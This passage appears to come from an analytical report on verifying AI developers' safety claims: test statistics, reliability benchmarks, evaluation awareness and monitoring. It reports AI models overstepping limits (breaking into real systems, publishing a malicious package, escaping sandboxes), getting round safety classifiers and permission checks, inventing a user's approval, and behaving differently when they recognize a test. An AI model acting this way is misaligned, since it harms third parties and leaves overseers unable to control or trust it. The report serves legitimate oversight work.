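| A restricted configuration, such as Mythos | The developer's approval |
| A snapshot without safeguards | Private access from the developer, with security precautions |
| Behavior in actual use | A sample of usage records, with users' privacy protected |
| A conclusion about risk | The internal evidence behind it, as in METR's reviews |

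Checking the released product is already practical for small groups. Anyone with an OpenAI key can run OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, whose code and prompts are public, and Im's 2,160 episodes cost about $88 to generate and judge. The human labels were probably harder to obtain.

Restricted models are harder to test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations to apply for Mythos access if they work on beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research. A group checking general claims in the card might not qualify. It could test Fable instead, but not on subjects that trigger the safeguards.

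Developers could let outsiders check part of an audit without giving them access to the model. Rhodes and Singer stored every prompt, response and judge instruction, so they could rescore the responses with a new judge without rerunning the tested models. If Anthropic released its audit transcripts in the same form, with dangerous details removed, people or other companies' models could grade them. This would test the judge's verdicts but not the quality of the scenarios. To prevent the developer from releasing only favorable transcripts, outsiders would need to choose a random sample from a complete list that the developer had fixed beforehand.

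## Whether behavior in tests shows behavior in use

Even an outsider with full access to a model learns only how it behaved in the situations tested, and customers will use it in many others. A failure may be too rare to appear in a test, and a success may not repeat on the next attempt. The model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

### What a clean record can establish

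Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times and never sees it delete a file it should have kept. If the true chance of this failure is *p* on every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

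*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If customers start a million such tasks a day, that rate would mean 1,000 wrongly deleted files a day. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million would take 3 million clean runs.

The bound is weaker when the runs resemble one another. Agent tasks are expensive to build, so the 3,000 runs might consist of 60 tasks with 50 runs each. If the agent only deletes the wrong file when two folders have similar names, and a task has no such folders, all 50 runs of that task will be clean and the last 49 will add almost nothing. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that a set is worth is

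*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. With *r* = 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 508 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.6%. If all runs of a task always turn out the same way, they are worth only 60, and the bound is 5%. Tasks built from one template reduce the number further.

In a coding test reported in Anthropic's September card, an automated attacker hid instructions in material the model had to read. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the attack success rate. But the test had only 40 scenarios, and if each counts as one observation, the bound is about 7%. The safeguards had also diverted about 64% of requests to an older model, so the requests left for Fable 5.1 may have been the less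 dangerous ones.

Large tests can reveal rare failures. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner of Anthropic saw Fable 5.1 use a compiler to retrieve files from outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If the true rate was one in 3,000, a tester running 300 trials would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing this. Anthropic accepts that some behaviors are too rare to characterize with any feasible number of tests and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations.

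Testers can still learn more from the same budget by running many different tasks a few times each. They can also search for the conditions that trigger a failure, which makes rare failures much easier to find, but the resulting failure rate applies only under those conditions. If an agent fails 30% of the time in a situation that arises in one task out of 100,000, that situation causes failures in three tasks out of a million. A card that reports only the 30% would be as misleading as one that reports only a clean record on ordinary tasks.

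### Right once and right every time

Ordinary benchmark scores can also hide failures that are fairly common. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same reasoning.

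Every model answered each question six times. The strictest measure is the chance that a model would be right on all of 16 answers, four for each question in a family. If a model was right on *c* of its six tries at a question, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. A single mistake has a large effect. With five right answers out of six, the formula gives 5/15, so a model that got 23 of a family's 24 answers right would score 96% on single tries but only 33% on the strict measure.

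| Model | Single try | Four tries at one question, all right | 16 tries across a family, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models did best on the strict measure, averaging 86%. Their scores on it differ by 12 points, but their single-try scores differ by only about 2, so a card that gave only single-try scores would make them look almost equal.

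A single-try score also combines two kinds of unreliability that affect users differently. Suppose one model always fails the same 4 questions out of 100, while another has a 4% chance of failing any question. Both score 96%. Over four tries at each question, the first model gets 96% of the questions right every time, but the second does so for only about 85%. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would help users of the second model but not users of the first, who can instead learn which questions to avoid.

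GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same questions repeatedly. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have answered about 92% of them correctly four times in a row, instead of 97.5%. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on this strict measure to questions that a model failed every time, and half to questions it sometimes got right.

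Testing variants of a question can reveal failures that repeating one question would miss. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers, so a benchmark that included only one of those three would have shown almost no problem. Within a family, failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. The value of 0.1 used earlier is therefore reasonable for variants of a task, but probably too low for repeated runs of the same task.

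The 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 16 correct answers in a row is a severe requirement. People did not take the same test, but on single tries at the original questions they were right 91% of the time, less often than any of the five models in the table. They might not have done better over 16 tries.

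Still, many uses of AI agents require repeated success. An agent that has to complete 20 steps, each with an independent 97.8% chance of success, will complete all of them only 64% of the time. A card could show this risk by reporting how many tasks a model solved on every run, next to its average score. Testers could also write variants for a sample of the tasks, since writing them for a whole benchmark would be expensive. More computing won't always make a model much more reliable. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

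### When a model recognizes a test

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a judge model search the subject model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Anthropic's September card reports a related measure, how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader during training when the prompt had not mentioned one. It did this in most long agentic coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. In alignment-related training tasks, the rate was about 5% at the end. The model really was being graded in these episodes, so its remarks were correct, and the rates do not show how often it suspects a test during ordinary work.

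A model may also recognize a test without writing this down. To find such cases, Anthropic used a program that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. For one long, simulated conversation about emotional support, the descriptions referred to a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned graders. This suggests that rates of test recognition based on written reasoning are too low, but it does not show by how much, because Anthropic applied the method mostly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, and the program's descriptions are sometimes made up.

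A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. In some of Anthropic's examples, the model seemed to recognize an evaluation, did not mention it, and behaved well, which could make it look safer than it is. In others, the model's internal activity suggested that it considered the environment fake, and it then took an action it had no permission to take. If it would have refused in a real setting, those tests made it look more dangerous than it is.

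A more controlled way to measure the effect is to tell a model about the test and compare its behavior with and without the notice. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with seven open-weight models in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*. The notice tended to make models working with tools less likely to submit false records or to use a tool that the prompt had warned against. It also tended to lower accuracy on hazardous questions relative to harmless ones, so a model that recognizes a test may look less capable than it is.

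These effects were weak, but this offers only limited reassurance about the strongest models. Qi and colleagues did not test any of the leading proprietary models, and a model might respond differently to a conclusion it reached itself than to a notice in a prompt. Testers could repeat the comparison for each new model, using more and less realistic versions of the same task. If behavior changes with realism, the card should report both results, because an average would describe neither situation.

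### Tests that reached real systems

A model can also wrongly believe that it is in a harmless test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its explanation.

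All four cases happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a secret. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its target, downloaded user data and deleted an account. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them had leaked to enter a security company's database.

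Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. When researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% as real. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the original model had been told in its prompt that it was offline and so had a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

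Mythos 5's behavior in a second experiment is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to settle on its plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged in its reasoning that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. What the model believed about the internet apparently had little influence on what it did.

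Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real. The tests also gave little indication of the problem when Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The other was trained without them and did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

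Anthropic has since built simulated scenarios based on this summer's incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The results below are shares of runs.

| Scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox during other technical work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
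| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 looks very dangerous in some scenarios and completely safe in others, so no single rate could describe how reckless it is. The observed rates of zero should also be reported with the number of runs. The hacking exercise had 150 runs, and if the others had as many, an observed rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2%.

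The rates from the hacking exercise could overstate or understate those in real use. They are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise for customers. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the setting as fake in some way, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 might have stopped if the systems had been real. But Mythos 5 also concluded that its setting was fake when it was on the real internet, and it did not stop, so a tester cannot simply discount harm that a model causes in a simulation.

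Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards apply. This is plausible, although the sandbox results show that Mythos 5 also behaved recklessly outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, involving no configuration error, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

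### Measuring real use

Developers can avoid some of these problems by monitoring what models do outside tests. Real use covers far more situations than any benchmark, and nobody has to make it look realistic. Anthropic has an automated system review its internal traffic, and the September card gives rates for Fable 5.1 per monitored completion, which is one response from the model:

- In fewer than 0.01%, it worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.
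- In fewer than 0.01%, it tried to get past malfunctioning permission checks.
- In fewer than 0.001%, it tried to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off.

In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it made up a quotation from the user giving that approval. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also puts attempts to circumvent restrictions below 0.01% of completions and calls this rate comparable to Mythos 5's. The later card describes Fable 5.1's rate as probably lower than Mythos 5's, but readers can't check that comparison because both figures are given only as "below 0.01%".

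These rates come from traffic inside Anthropic, which includes evaluation transcripts as well as employees' work, so they do not describe customers' use. A rate per completion can also sound more reassuring than a rate per task. If an agent's task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, about 2% of tasks will contain at least one.

The figures also count what the monitor caught, which may differ greatly from what happened. The two are related by

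true rate = flagged rate × share of flags that are correct/share of real cases that the monitor catches.

If a monitor flags 0.008% of completions, 90% of those flags are correct, and it catches a quarter of all violations, the true violation rate is about 0.03%. A developer can estimate the share of violations the monitor catches by planting known violations in the traffic and counting how many it flags.

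Anthropic ran its monitoring system on the incident transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In another incident, involving an internal research model, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model had not described the harm in its own words. Running a monitor both with and without the reasoning would catch more than either method alone. Anthropic's newer monitors for sandbox escapes reliably caught all this behavior, but the company built them after learning of such cases, so unfamiliar cases would be a harder test.

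These results weaken the card's statement that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception by Fable 5.1. The monitor can find actions that leave a clear record, such as a command that switches off a permission check, but it is less likely to find misconduct that comes with a persuasive explanation. Monitoring also provides little evidence about many abilities. For example, a transcript of legal advice rarely shows whether the advice was right.

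Even with complete access, Anthropic had trouble finding all four incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Outsiders cannot repeat such a search because the transcripts are confidential, and many contain private or commercially sensitive material. The fullest outside review of several companies so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they monitored those models. The companies could not veto the report, but they decided which of their unpublished information it could include. Any of them could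 have withdrawn earlier without the public finding out. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

In September, Anthropic agreed to a deeper METR investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. This could test Anthropic's account of those incidents. To check the published monitoring rates, an outsider would also need to know how many completions the monitor reviewed and what share of planted violations it caught. People would then have to read a random sample of the completions it did not flag. This sample would have to be very large because violations are so rare. Even 3,000 unflagged completions with no violations would leave an upper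 bound of 0.1%, ten times the rate Anthropic reports.
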